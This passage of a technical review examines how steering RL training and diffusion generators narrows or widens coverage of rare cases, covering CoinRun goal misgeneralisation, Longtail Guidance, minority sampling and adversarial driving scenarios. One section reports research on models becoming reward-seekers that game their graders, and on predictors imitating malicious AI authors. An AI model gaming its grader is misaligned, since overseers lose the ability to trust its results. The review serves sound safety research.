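Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover diversity by varying the weight of the KL penalty, β, from 0.01 to 1. Higher values made summaries of the same post less varied and generally worse, even though they should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Training presumably did not reach the optimum, so a developer can't assume that a higher β will restore lost variety.

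RLHF may generalise better than SFT because it trains a model on more of the situations that the model will create in use. In SFT, the model only practises continuing text that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. If this is right, RLHF can widen the range of training situations even as it narrows the range of outputs. A second hypothesis, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to Yoav Goldberg, is that SFT can train a model to state things that its own knowledge doesn't support. Kirk and colleagues did not test either hypothesis.

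The study tested a shift from one ordinary kind of input to another, not to inputs that are rare in the sense that matters for safety. News articles and requests with several steps are common on the web, and the base model had probably read many of them before any tuning.

Newer work on reasoning supports the earlier result on generalisation. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (ICML 2026) reports that SFT often confines a model to the kinds of reasoning it has seen, while reinforcement learning significantly improves performance on tasks that combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. The paper attributes this to skills that the model can reuse in new combinations. Such skills would help with a rare case made of ordinary parts, such as two common faults occurring at once, but not with one that requires a step the model has never learned.

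Narrow output is a disadvantage when a system can try many times, because training may leave it with fewer successful lines of reasoning (*MS-TTRL*, 2026). But a self-driving car gets only one attempt at a braking decision, so a higher chance of being right the first time may matter more than a wide range of alternatives.

### More levels from the same generator

In experiments with agents, researchers can directly control the training situations. Many of these experiments use CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep the test levels separate from the training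 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply and saw about 2 million different levels. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels. The difference was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent with the unlimited supply did best. Because all nine agents had the same amount of practice, the number of different levels explains the results.

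A larger network also did better on new levels, regardless of the number of training levels. When agents trained on a fixed set of 500 levels, covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles improved results. This resembles domain randomisation, a robotics technique that varies a simulation so that the robot copes better with the real world.

Cobbe and colleagues found that making agents act more randomly during training improved their performance on new levels more than any of the standard methods for preventing overfitting. They tried replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones and, separately, rewarding the agent for making less predictable choices. Both methods helped by similar amounts, though these agents also trained for twice as long as most of the others.

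More varied output probably did improve generalisation here, because an agent that jumps at odd moments reaches places that a more predictable agent never visits. A language model that answers separate questions doesn't get this benefit, since its answer to one question doesn't determine which question comes next. Results on the output diversity of chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to agents, and vice versa.

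The test levels in this experiment came from the same generator as the training levels. The generator always put the coin at the far right, so even 2 million levels contained no example of a coin anywhere else.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

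Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent trains on an intended reward R, and in a new environment it acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward R′. To separate this from mere confusion, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level. Let p_agt(τ) be the path's probability averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over policies that don't aim at anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

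$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Neither a low score nor a fairly good one is enough by itself to establish whether narrow training made an agent fail in unfamiliar situations. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, collected it in about 55.5%, so most of the coins must have been in its path. The paper suggests that the agent's small lead might come from avoiding monsters and lava, so an agent could succeed in nearly 60% of levels without pursuing the coin at all.

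Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so it may have had a weak tendency to collect it.

They produced similar failures in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | Agent's behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Runs to the right-hand end |
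| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Goes to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The keys game most closely resembles what steering does to a data set. The test changed only the relative frequencies of keys and chests, both of which the agent had seen throughout training. While keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good way to open chests, and the agent kept doing it when keys were plentiful. The habit only wasted time in this game, but it shows that a change in frequencies can alter what an agent learns to pursue even when nothing has disappeared from the training set.

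### A small number of the right examples

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much better at going to the coin in the test. Randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

Average reward barely reveals the problem. Suppose a coin worth 10 is placed randomly in 2% of the training levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. An agent that always reaches the right-hand end safely, and runs into a randomly placed coin half of the time by chance, earns an average reward of 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that always goes to the coin. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 examples in which going right may miss the coin, and training can evidently make use of them.

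If a steered level generator made those levels 100 times rarer, only 20 of the 100,000 would remain. The agent that always runs right would then average a reward of 9.999, so training could improve its reward very little. The 2% result doesn't show that 20 levels would be enough. It also comes from a game in which each episode clearly did or did not include the relevant variation, whereas a rare road hazard may look different each time.

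The extra examples don't have to match the test exactly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere in a level. This variation was enough to distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end", even though the leftmost 80% of each level never contained a coin during training.

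Agents trained in mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. These experiments therefore don't give developers a general minimum share of varied examples to use. The share needed depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn and how often it fails during training.

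Both games already varied widely in layout, obstacles and difficulty. This variety helped the agents learn to play well, but it didn't teach them which goal to pursue, because the goal was still linked to its location. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires a varied training environment, since an agent that has only memorised a few levels has no skills to use in a new one. It also requires a proxy, which is something that correlates with the reward during training but not later.

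More diverse training could make failures worse if it omits the situation that separates the intended goal from its proxy. An agent with poor general skills may crash or get stuck in an unfamiliar situation, which can be serious. Training it on thousands more ordinary situations could improve its skills but leave it with the wrong goal, and it can then use those skills to reach much worse outcomes.

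*TRACE* describes a method for training language-model agents in abilities they lack. The method compares an agent's successes with its failures to identify missing abilities, builds synthetic training environments for those abilities, and uses reinforcement learning to train small add-on modules in them. On τ2-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, it raised the agent's score by 14.1 points, 7.4 points more than the best alternative did. On ToolSandBox, another test, the agent gained 7 perfect scores, 4 more than with the best alternative.

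These gains suggest that training works better when it targets known weaknesses. But *TRACE* builds training environments from failures the agent has already had, so a situation that never arises in its trial runs can't lead to a new one. Developers would have to add such a situation deliberately, much as the researchers had to think of moving the coin.

### Agents that learn from steered experience

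The CoinRun experiments show what happens when a training set lacks a situation, but researchers removed that situation by hand. Testing whether steering has the same effect would require training agents on the output of a guided generator.

In 2024, Matthew Jackson and colleagues introduced policy-guided diffusion, a method for agents that must learn from recorded experience because practising in the real world would be slow or dangerous. A diffusion model learns to generate whole sequences of situations and actions like those in the recordings. Guidance then pushes the generated actions toward those the agent in training would choose. Without guidance, the generated experience mostly reflects the recorded behaviour, which may differ a good deal from the agent's.

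Ideally, the result is another tilted distribution. If p(τ) is the probability of a generated sequence τ, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the agent takes action a_t in situation s_t, guidance of strength λ gives

$$p_\lambda(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)^{\lambda}$$

The score is a product over all the steps, so small differences compound. Suppose the agent gives each action in an ordinary ten-step sequence a probability of 0.9, and each action in an unusual recovery of the same length, such as steering out of a skid, a probability of 0.6. The recovery becomes about 58 times rarer relative to the ordinary sequence at λ = 1, and about 3,300 times rarer at λ = 2. An agent that does not yet give the recovery actions a high probability would then get hardly any examples of them.

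This is a prediction from the formula, and the opposite could happen. If the recordings contain few recoveries but the agent tends to attempt them, guidance makes recoveries more common. Jackson and colleagues reported that the generated experience improved average performance for several standard learning methods and tasks. Average performance doesn't show whether agents became better or worse in rare situations.

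No published study appears to have trained agents or robots on experience generated at several guidance strengths and then measured how often they fail in a specific rare situation. The closest studies trained image classifiers on images generated at several guidance strengths, but classifiers do not act, and the test images were mostly ordinary photographs. Other research steers generators toward driving hazards, but it does not test what is left out when generators are steered strongly toward typical scenes.

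Such an experiment would have to create the rare situation on purpose. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each result over 10,000 episodes, but a test of that size could easily miss a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. An agent that always fails in that situation loses only 0.01 percentage points of average success. Placing the agent in the situation a few hundred times, as the researchers did with the misplaced coin, would reveal the failure.

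The experiment would also need a comparison that adds a few examples of the missing situation to the strongly guided experience. If those examples restored performance, missing coverage would be the likely cause of the failure. If they didn't, the guided experience might be unrealistic in some other way.

### When concentrated output is safer

Steering should remove some outputs, and this is a central aim of steering in the account of language models given in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a language model before tuning as a predictor of the text that would appear in the world in a given context. A good predictor does not favour helpful or honest text, so if the context suggests that a malicious AI system wrote the next passage, it predicts what such a system would write.

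As a remedy, they propose conditioning, which means restricting the model to contexts in which the likely author is trustworthy, such as a careful human researcher. The simplest way to do this is with a prompt, but they also count fine-tuning as conditioning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. On this account, steering would have failed if the model still produced the full variety of its original distribution, because its output would still include the dangerous text.

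Losing rare cases helps the developer when those cases are harmful answers. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, it does so about 100 times in a million. Steering that makes such answers 100 times rarer leaves about one. For a widely used system, that is a large benefit, and it may justify slightly more monotonous output.

But developers can condition a model only on what its training data can record. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on the camera showing the diamond still allows futures in which a thief has taken it and put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, steering toward text that looks trustworthy may leave text that only looks that way, and concentrating the output further doesn't help distinguish it from text that is trustworthy.

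Giving a narrow range of answers does not limit the range of questions a model receives. A chatbot that gives the same sensible advice to everyone with a headache will serve most of them well but could seriously fail someone who describes a stroke. A narrow range of answers is safer when one response suits every situation in which the model gives it. When similar-looking situations call for different responses, the model has to tell them apart, and it needs training examples to do so.

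Kirk and colleagues recommend SFT over RLHF for red teaming, in which one model writes prompts to expose another model's failures, because this requires a wide variety of prompts. A developer might therefore want varied output from the model used for testing, even if they want concentrated output from the model that serves users.

### What varied training may also teach

Varied training may have its own risk. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not the developers intended that behavior.

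Variety might have this effect because it reduces how much practice a model gets with tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose 10,000 training episodes are divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets 1,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that carries over perfectly to every environment gets all 10,000 episodes in both cases. With enough environments, the general strategy has a large advantage, even if it was less likely at the start.

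The more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* classifies each attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not, and lets both the habit and the skill spread between similar environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed before it takes over, and this relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations in which some environments were more similar to each other than others gave the same general result.

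That result assumes that reward-seeking works better on average than solving the task directly, and that it carries over to new environments at least as well as direct skills do. The second assumption is questionable because other abilities also carry over well. A reader of the post cited arithmetic, which probably helps in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore strengthen useful general skills at least as much as reward-seeking. The post itself warns against taking the model's details seriously before experiments have tested them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis.

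Even if a model becomes a reward-seeker, it could behave well or badly in unfamiliar situations. It might act well by working out what a good grader would want, or it might look for ways to earn a high score without doing the job. These two strategies can be hard to tell apart on familiar tasks, just as "go right" and "get the coin" were.

The concern applies less to the remedy that worked in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the existing levels. This removed an unwanted shortcut without making the training much broader. A developer who knows which situation is missing can make a similar change. A developer has more reason to check for reward-seeking when adding thousands of loosely related environments in the hope of covering unknown cases.

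Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or another authority wanted a different one. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. A replication by vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), did not find this effect in Olmo 3. Both studies varied the amount of reinforcement learning but not the diversity of its environments, so they don't show whether broader training makes reward-seeking more likely.

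## Steering generators toward rare and dangerous cases

Developers can also choose a steering score that is higher for unusual or dangerous cases, so that the model generates them more often. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that steering destroys coverage. The approach has clearly helped image classification for classes with few real examples. It is harder to tell whether such steering covers the range of hazards that a self-driving car might meet.

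### Scores that favour rare cases

The most direct choice is a score that rises as an image becomes less probable. If s(x) = 1/p(x), the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x)^(1−k). Suppose a generator produces two equally varied kinds of image, one of which makes up 1% of its output. At k = 0.5, that share rises to about 9%.

Steering a generator only toward low-probability images can produce noise, because pure static is far less probable than any rare photograph. Researchers in minority sampling, which means generating unusual but realistic samples, therefore look for low-probability images that still resemble real data.

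Another option is to reward the generator for producing examples that leave the classifier a developer wants to improve uncertain. These examples may be neither rare nor hard for other models. In *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared two classifiers of flower photographs with similar overall accuracy, 71% and 74%, and found that their accuracies on individual kinds of flower differed by more than 30 percentage points on average.

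### Longtail Guidance step by step

In Longtail Guidance, Hayden and colleagues add several copies of the final layer to a trained classifier and train only these copies, so the classifier's own predictions stay the same. Each training image updates only the copy that does best on it. This makes the copies differ, so they tend to give conflicting predictions for unfamiliar images.

Let p_j be the class probabilities from copy j, K the number of copies, and H the entropy, which is higher when probabilities are more spread out. The signal is

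$$f(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j p_j\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j H(p_j)$$

If three copies each assign all their probability to a different class, their average prediction is spread evenly over the three classes. The first term is then log 3, or 1.10, and the second is zero. If all three copies assign equal probability to the three classes, both terms are 1.10 and f is zero, because the image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. In practice, the first term alone worked slightly better as a guide, probably because it is also high for ambiguous images.

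Ordinary classifier guidance would need a classifier trained on noisy images. Longtail Guidance avoids this by estimating the finished picture x̂ from the noisy image z at each step and running the existing classifier on that estimate. It then steers toward a higher f in the same way as classifier guidance:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon(z) - w\,\sigma\,\nabla_z f(\hat x(z))$$

Here w is the strength of the extra guidance, and the prompt still names the class. Hayden and colleagues chose w so that the classifier gave the intended class a lower probability than it gave for unguided images, but still well above zero. The guided images more often showed objects that were half hidden, cut off or seen from extreme angles. The researchers generated new images at intervals during training, because the cases that confuse a classifier change as it learns.

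They tested the method on ImageNet-LT, the version of ImageNet with rare classes, by adding 24 generated images to each of its 1,000 classes.

| Training data | Many real images (100 or more) | Medium (20 to 99) | Few (5 to 19) | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 72.7% | 56.6% | 40.4% | 60.6% |
| With ordinary generated images | 71.8% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 61.5% |
| With Longtail Guidance | 71.4% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 61.9% |

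Ordinary generated images raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 3.9 points, since 24 images are a large addition to a class with 5 to 19 photographs. Guidance raised it by another 5.7 points but lowered it by 0.4 points in each of the other two groups. Overall accuracy therefore rose by only 0.4 points, which greatly understates the benefit to the rarest classes.

Longtail Guidance also greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which a lower guidance scale had helped little. A classifier trained only on real images was 8.7% accurate. Adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images raised accuracy to 11.2%, while adding images made with Longtail Guidance instead raised it to 22.1%, which still left more than three quarters of the photographs misclassified.

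Some of the paper's largest gains probably come from something other than guidance. On a set of pet photographs, guided images led to 82.0% accuracy at the best guidance weight, 50, compared with 57.9% for ordinary Stable Diffusion images. But a weight of 1 already gave 76.8%. The researchers generated the ordinary images all at once instead of in stages, and used prompts that included oil paintings and sketches. Either difference could explain much of the gap. Accuracy fell back to 79.1% at a weight of 200, so steering toward the tail can also be too strong.

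Developers can also use the method to learn which kinds of images are difficult for their classifier. Hayden and colleagues had one model describe the guided flower images and another turn the descriptions into prompts. Images generated from these prompts without guidance raised accuracy from 74.1% to 84.3%, while handwritten prompts raised it to 78.8%. A developer can read such descriptions and collect real photographs of the same kind.

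The method can only help with cases the generator can produce. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the rare classes of ImageNet-LT may have been common in the generator's own training data. Generation also slowed to about a sixth of its usual speed.

### Minority sampling

*Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) generates unusual images with less computation by changing only the start of generation. It raises the variance of the initial noise from 1 to γ², which makes unusual starting points more common. It also skips some of the earliest steps, which would otherwise erase the difference.

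If the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the output variance is 1 + α²(γ² − 1), where α is the fraction of the original signal that remains at the step where generation begins and γ² is the variance of the starting noise. At the usual first step, α is almost zero, so extra noise alone has almost no effect. With α = 0.3 and γ² = 4, the output variance rises to 1.27, and samples more than three original standard deviations from the mean become nearly three times as common.

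On real images, this reversed the usual effect of guidance, raising recall and lowering precision. Um and colleagues measured both against the most unusual real photographs. On celebrity faces, recall rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while precision fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The changes were smaller on ImageNet, where recall rose from 0.39 to 0.45 and precision fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The strength needs to be chosen carefully, because in one sweep precision fell from 0.77 at γ² = 4 to 0.05 at γ² = 9.

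Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that such methods define rarity by the generator's own training data, which may be a poor sample of the world. They measure it instead with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million varied pictures. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. Let J be the table of how each of these numbers responds to small changes in the picture x, and σᵢ its singular values, which measure the strength of the response in different directions. The score is

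$$JS(x) = \sum_i \log \sigma_i(J(x))$$

Earlier research found that this score tends to be higher for common kinds of pictures, so Park and Um guide generation toward lower values. They approximate the sum with about the ten largest singular values because the full calculation is too slow. They don't guide the first fifth of the steps, because the estimate of the finished picture is still too blurred for the encoder.

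To test whether the unusual images were useful, they trained classifiers on real images plus generated ones to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as hair colour. They compared Boost-and-Skip with SGMS, an earlier method that takes its guidance from the diffusion model alone. F1 combines a classifier's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, with its recall, the share of real cases it detects. The last column gives F1 recalculated from the paper's average precision and recall.

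| Added images | Number | Reported F1 | Recalculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| Ordinary generated images | 50,000 | 0.742 | 0.756 |
| SGMS | 50,000 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 50,000 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Park and Um's method | 30,000 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Ordinary generated images slightly lowered F1, so the gains did not come just from having more training data. Park and Um's method did best with the fewest images, but its reported lead is probably too large. An F1 averaged over 40 attributes should be lower than one calculated from average precision and recall, and in the other four rows it is lower by about 0.013. In the row for Park and Um's method the two are equal, which suggests that its F1 was calculated differently. With F1 calculated the same way for both methods, the lead over SGMS shrinks from 0.018 to 0.005. Accuracy was nearly the same for all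 three minority methods, at 0.902 or 0.903.

### Irrelevant rarities

An image can be statistically rare for reasons that don't matter. Park and Um give the example of a dog on a white background, which may be unusual in one training set but is ordinary in the world.

Park and Um's own measure has a similar weakness. When they used it to pick the 25 most unusual pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. They regard this as a sign that the measure finds meaningful rarity. For safety testing, however, a selection with 84% of its pictures from two classes is narrow, and an encoder trained on web pictures has no information about which rare objects cause accidents.

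In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched inside image generators for attributes that the models can draw but seldom do. They split the models' internal activity into separate features and looked for those that were rarely active. This worked in a small test with known rare attributes, but in real models a rarely active feature may be noise. They therefore multiplied each feature's rarity by its distinctiveness, which is how far the images that activate it differ in meaning from the average image. They also found that suppressing a dominant attribute spreads the freed probability unevenly over the rarer ones, so steering away from typical outputs does not help all rare cases equally.

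A distinctiveness score filters out noise but does not measure danger. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night looks much like the rest of the street, so would score lower than a harmless circus parade.

### From ordinary traffic to collisions

Researchers who study driving can avoid this problem by steering generators toward dangerous cases. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous moments, and even some ordinary objects are scarce. Hayden and colleagues note that Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of road images, has about one train for every 10,000 cars.

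*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. Given two seconds of traffic, the model generates the next six. Without steering, it produces ordinary driving. A smaller network scores the other vehicles' movements by how likely they are to cause a collision with the car under test, with a penalty for collisions among the other vehicles. At every denoising step, the gradient of this score pushes the movements toward a crash with the tested car. To test a different planner (the software that decides how a car moves), developers need to adjust only the small network.

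Xie and colleagues attacked a simple rule-based planner and compared their method with three others: AdvSim, which searches directly for harmful manoeuvres; Strive, which searches within a learned model of traffic; and Adv-RL, which trains a hostile driver by reinforcement learning. Replay repeats the recorded traffic, which does not react to the tested car.

| Method | Collision rate of the tested planner | Other vehicles that hit one another | Departure from real motion (lower is better) |
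|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 8.45% | 0% | 0.14 |
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 0.94% | 3.48 |
| Strive | 10.33% | 0.43% | 2.64 |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 5.21% | 7.48 |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 0.27% | 2.49 |

AdvDiffuser produced the most realistic traffic of the four attack methods, but it raised the collision rate by only 2.6 points over replay, compared with 10.1 points for AdvSim. AdvDiffuser's hazards transferred well between planners. When Xie and colleagues trained its small network against either of two other planners, the rule-based planner still crashed in 11.0% or 11.5% of cases. AdvSim's collision rate fell to about 16% in the same test.

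They measured diversity only before adding the guidance toward collisions. The average spread of the vehicles' final positions was then 14.7 metres, slightly more than Strive's 14.5 and much more than AdvSim's 3.1. Such a figure can mean little by itself, since a failed variant of their model reached a spread of 3,549 metres because its vehicles ended up hundreds of metres from any plausible position.

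### Many collisions of few kinds

Neither the collision rate nor the spread of positions shows how many kinds of hazard a generator produces. Steering toward collisions may well reduce that number, because it favours whichever crashes are easiest to cause. Suppose ordinary traffic contains three equally common kinds of dangerous encounter, and the planner crashes in 30% of the first kind, 20% of the second and 5% of the third. If the score is the chance of a crash, exact tilting gives these shares:

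| Strength k | Share of the 30% kind | Share of the 20% kind | Share of the 5% kind | Overall collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| 1 | 55% | 36% | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 0.4% | 28% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.01% | 29% |

The collision rate keeps rising as steering gets stronger, so the generator improves by the usual measure even as one kind of hazard nearly disappears. That hazard might be the one most likely to kill someone. This can happen even when the generated scenarios transfer well between planners, because the same easily produced crash may work against all of them. Generators of prompts for safety tests can also converge on a few kinds of failure.

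A developer could detect the problem by sorting the generated crashes into kinds and counting each kind at several guidance strengths. Retraining a planner on some kinds of crash and testing it on others would show whether the hazards are useful for training. Xie and colleagues did neither, because they aimed to expose failures in existing planners. They also question how much very unlikely hazards contribute to real safety, and suggest estimating how likely each generated scene is to occur.

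The retrained planner would have to drive in the test, not just predict what other drivers do. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a review of generative models for driving by Zeng and Dong (2026), cites results in which systems with similar prediction errors had success rates from 20% to 100% in complex city traffic. The review also warns that tuning a driving system on safety rewards can narrow its behaviour to cautious choices and make it worse at complex interactions. A planner might therefore pass a test made up of generated crash scenarios by braking in all of them.

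### Asking for a particular hazard

Specifying the hazard can keep a generator from converging on the easiest crashes. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a user describe the hazard in words, such as a car that cuts in and causes a rear-end collision. A language model controls both the hostile car and the threatened car step by step in a simulation, while a second language model checks each plan and sends back corrections. The resulting paths follow the instruction but may not look like human driving, so the system keeps only a few key points from each path. These points guide a diffusion model that regenerates the full movements of all the vehicles.

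Jiang and colleagues report that, on recordings of motorway traffic, their method does better overall than earlier ones on danger, realism and control. The main advantage for coverage is that a developer can request each hazard on a list equally often, however hard it is to produce, though the developer still needs a source for that list. The language model also controls the threatened car and may keep it at a constant speed until the crash, so some of these scenes could be easy for a planner that brakes in time.

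SynDiff-AD, another system in Zeng and Dong's review, generates images of conditions that are scarce in the recordings, such as rainy nights. Training on these images made driving models more robust in such conditions.

As early as 2018, and without guided diffusion, Daniel Fremont and colleagues showed the benefit of adding a specified case. They introduced Scenic, a programming language in which developers describe a type of scene and a program generates random examples of it. They used it to make images in which one car partly hides another, a case that a car detector handled badly. When they replaced 5% of the training images with these, the detector improved on overlapping cars and did no worse on the original test set. The amount of training data stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from its content. Since the added images and the new test both showed overlapping cars,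 we cannot tell from this result whether the detector also got better at hard cases that nobody had described.

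## Methods that preserve diversity under strong steering

Even perfect steering makes low-scoring cases rarer, but real methods can remove more diversity than the goal requires. A better method could avoid this extra loss.

To preserve diversity under strong steering, a method has to give more variety at the same quality and the same adherence to the request. More variety alone isn't enough evidence, because steering less also increases it. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, therefore argues for comparing methods over a whole range of settings. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), most evaluations of language models measure quality or diversity in isolation.

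### Guidance at middle noise levels only

Standard guidance uses the same scale γ at every sampling step. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) applies guidance only in the middle steps. It turns guidance off by setting γ to 1 in the early steps, when the image is mostly noise, and in the last steps.

Guidance reduces diversity most in the early steps because the image's layout is not yet settled. In a one-dimensional example, guidance at γ = 6 made one of two peaks disappear almost entirely, and turning guidance off at high noise restored both peaks. The example used perfect noise predictions, so guidance caused the loss, not a badly trained network. This result fits Jin and colleagues' account of early guidance.

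On ImageNet, limiting guidance to an interval of 6 out of 32 steps improved the largest model's FID from 1.81 to 1.40. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues varied γ from 1 to 4, interval guidance did better mainly by raising recall, with little change in precision. It also made sampling from Stable Diffusion XL over 20% faster, because the model needs no unprompted prediction outside the interval. However, the best interval differs between models, and the researchers chose the one for Stable Diffusion XL by eye.

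### Guidance by a weaker version of the same model

Classifier-free guidance pushes a sample away from what the model would predict without the prompt. This moves it toward images typical of the prompt, but also away from poor images, because unprompted predictions are less accurate. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, isolate the second effect with autoguidance. They replace the unprompted prediction with one from a smaller, less trained version of the model that receives the same prompt:

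$$\tilde D(z,c) = D_{\text{weak}}(z,c) + \gamma\,[D_{\text{strong}}(z,c) - D_{\text{weak}}(z,c)]$$

Here D is a network's estimate of the finished picture. The weak model tends to make larger versions of the strong model's errors, so the difference between their estimates points away from those errors. Guidance changes almost nothing where the two estimates agree.

With a small ImageNet model, FID was 2.56 without guidance, 2.23 with classifier-free guidance, 1.68 with interval guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance. Karras and colleagues did not report precision or recall. Their evidence that autoguidance preserves variety is the lower FID, sample images, and a two-dimensional test in which classifier-free guidance left whole branches of the distribution without samples and autoguidance did not. Training the weak model used for autoguidance added 3.6% to the training compute of the small model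 and about 11% to that of the largest.

Autoguidance could make rare kinds of image more or less common. In the ideal case, a kind of image becomes more common if the weak model produces it less often than the strong model does, and less common if the weak model produces it more often. Karras and colleagues did not measure this.

The two models also need compatible faults. When the researchers damaged one model with dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network) and the other with extra input noise, guidance didn't help. Suitable weak versions of today's large generators are usually unavailable. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes making a weak version from the main model by switching on dropout during sampling, but Karras and colleagues found that artificial damage to a main model did not produce a useful guide.

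Yuan, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance*, found that autoguidance left many implausible samples when a model was poorly trained and had many classes to learn. They use classifier-free guidance in the early steps and guidance from a weaker model in the later ones. This seems to conflict with Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' interval guidance, which switches classifier-free guidance off in the early steps. The results may differ partly because Yuan and colleagues compared individual predictions with the best possible ones, while Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared whole sets of finished images. A poorly trained model may also have a greater need for classifier-free guidance in the early steps.

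### Choosing the scale by matching variance

A diffusion model learns to predict the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, and averages vary less than individual images. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, choose the guidance scale that restores the missing variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}[D_\gamma(z)] = \operatorname{Var}[x_0]$$

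The rule sets the variance of guided predictions over many noisy images equal to the variance of real images. This gives a quadratic equation for the guidance scale γ, which can be solved using a few hundred real images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the solution is 7.44, almost exactly the default of 7.5. The rule mainly explains the scales that people already use and is not designed to increase diversity. Matching the total variance also doesn't guarantee that a rare kind of image will still appear, since samples can spread out among common kinds instead.

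Backour and colleagues compared several settings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They calculated precision and recall with two image encoders, Inception and DINOv2. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Guidance | Precision / recall, Inception | Precision / recall, DINOv2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, γ = 4.5 (published) | 0.685 / 0.461 | 0.744 / 0.555 | 0.2715 |
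| Constant, γ = 4.14 (variance-matched) | 0.684 / 0.454 | 0.748 / 0.570 | 0.2713 |
| Variance-matched at each noise level | 0.667 / 0.440 | 0.765 / 0.578 | 0.2749 |
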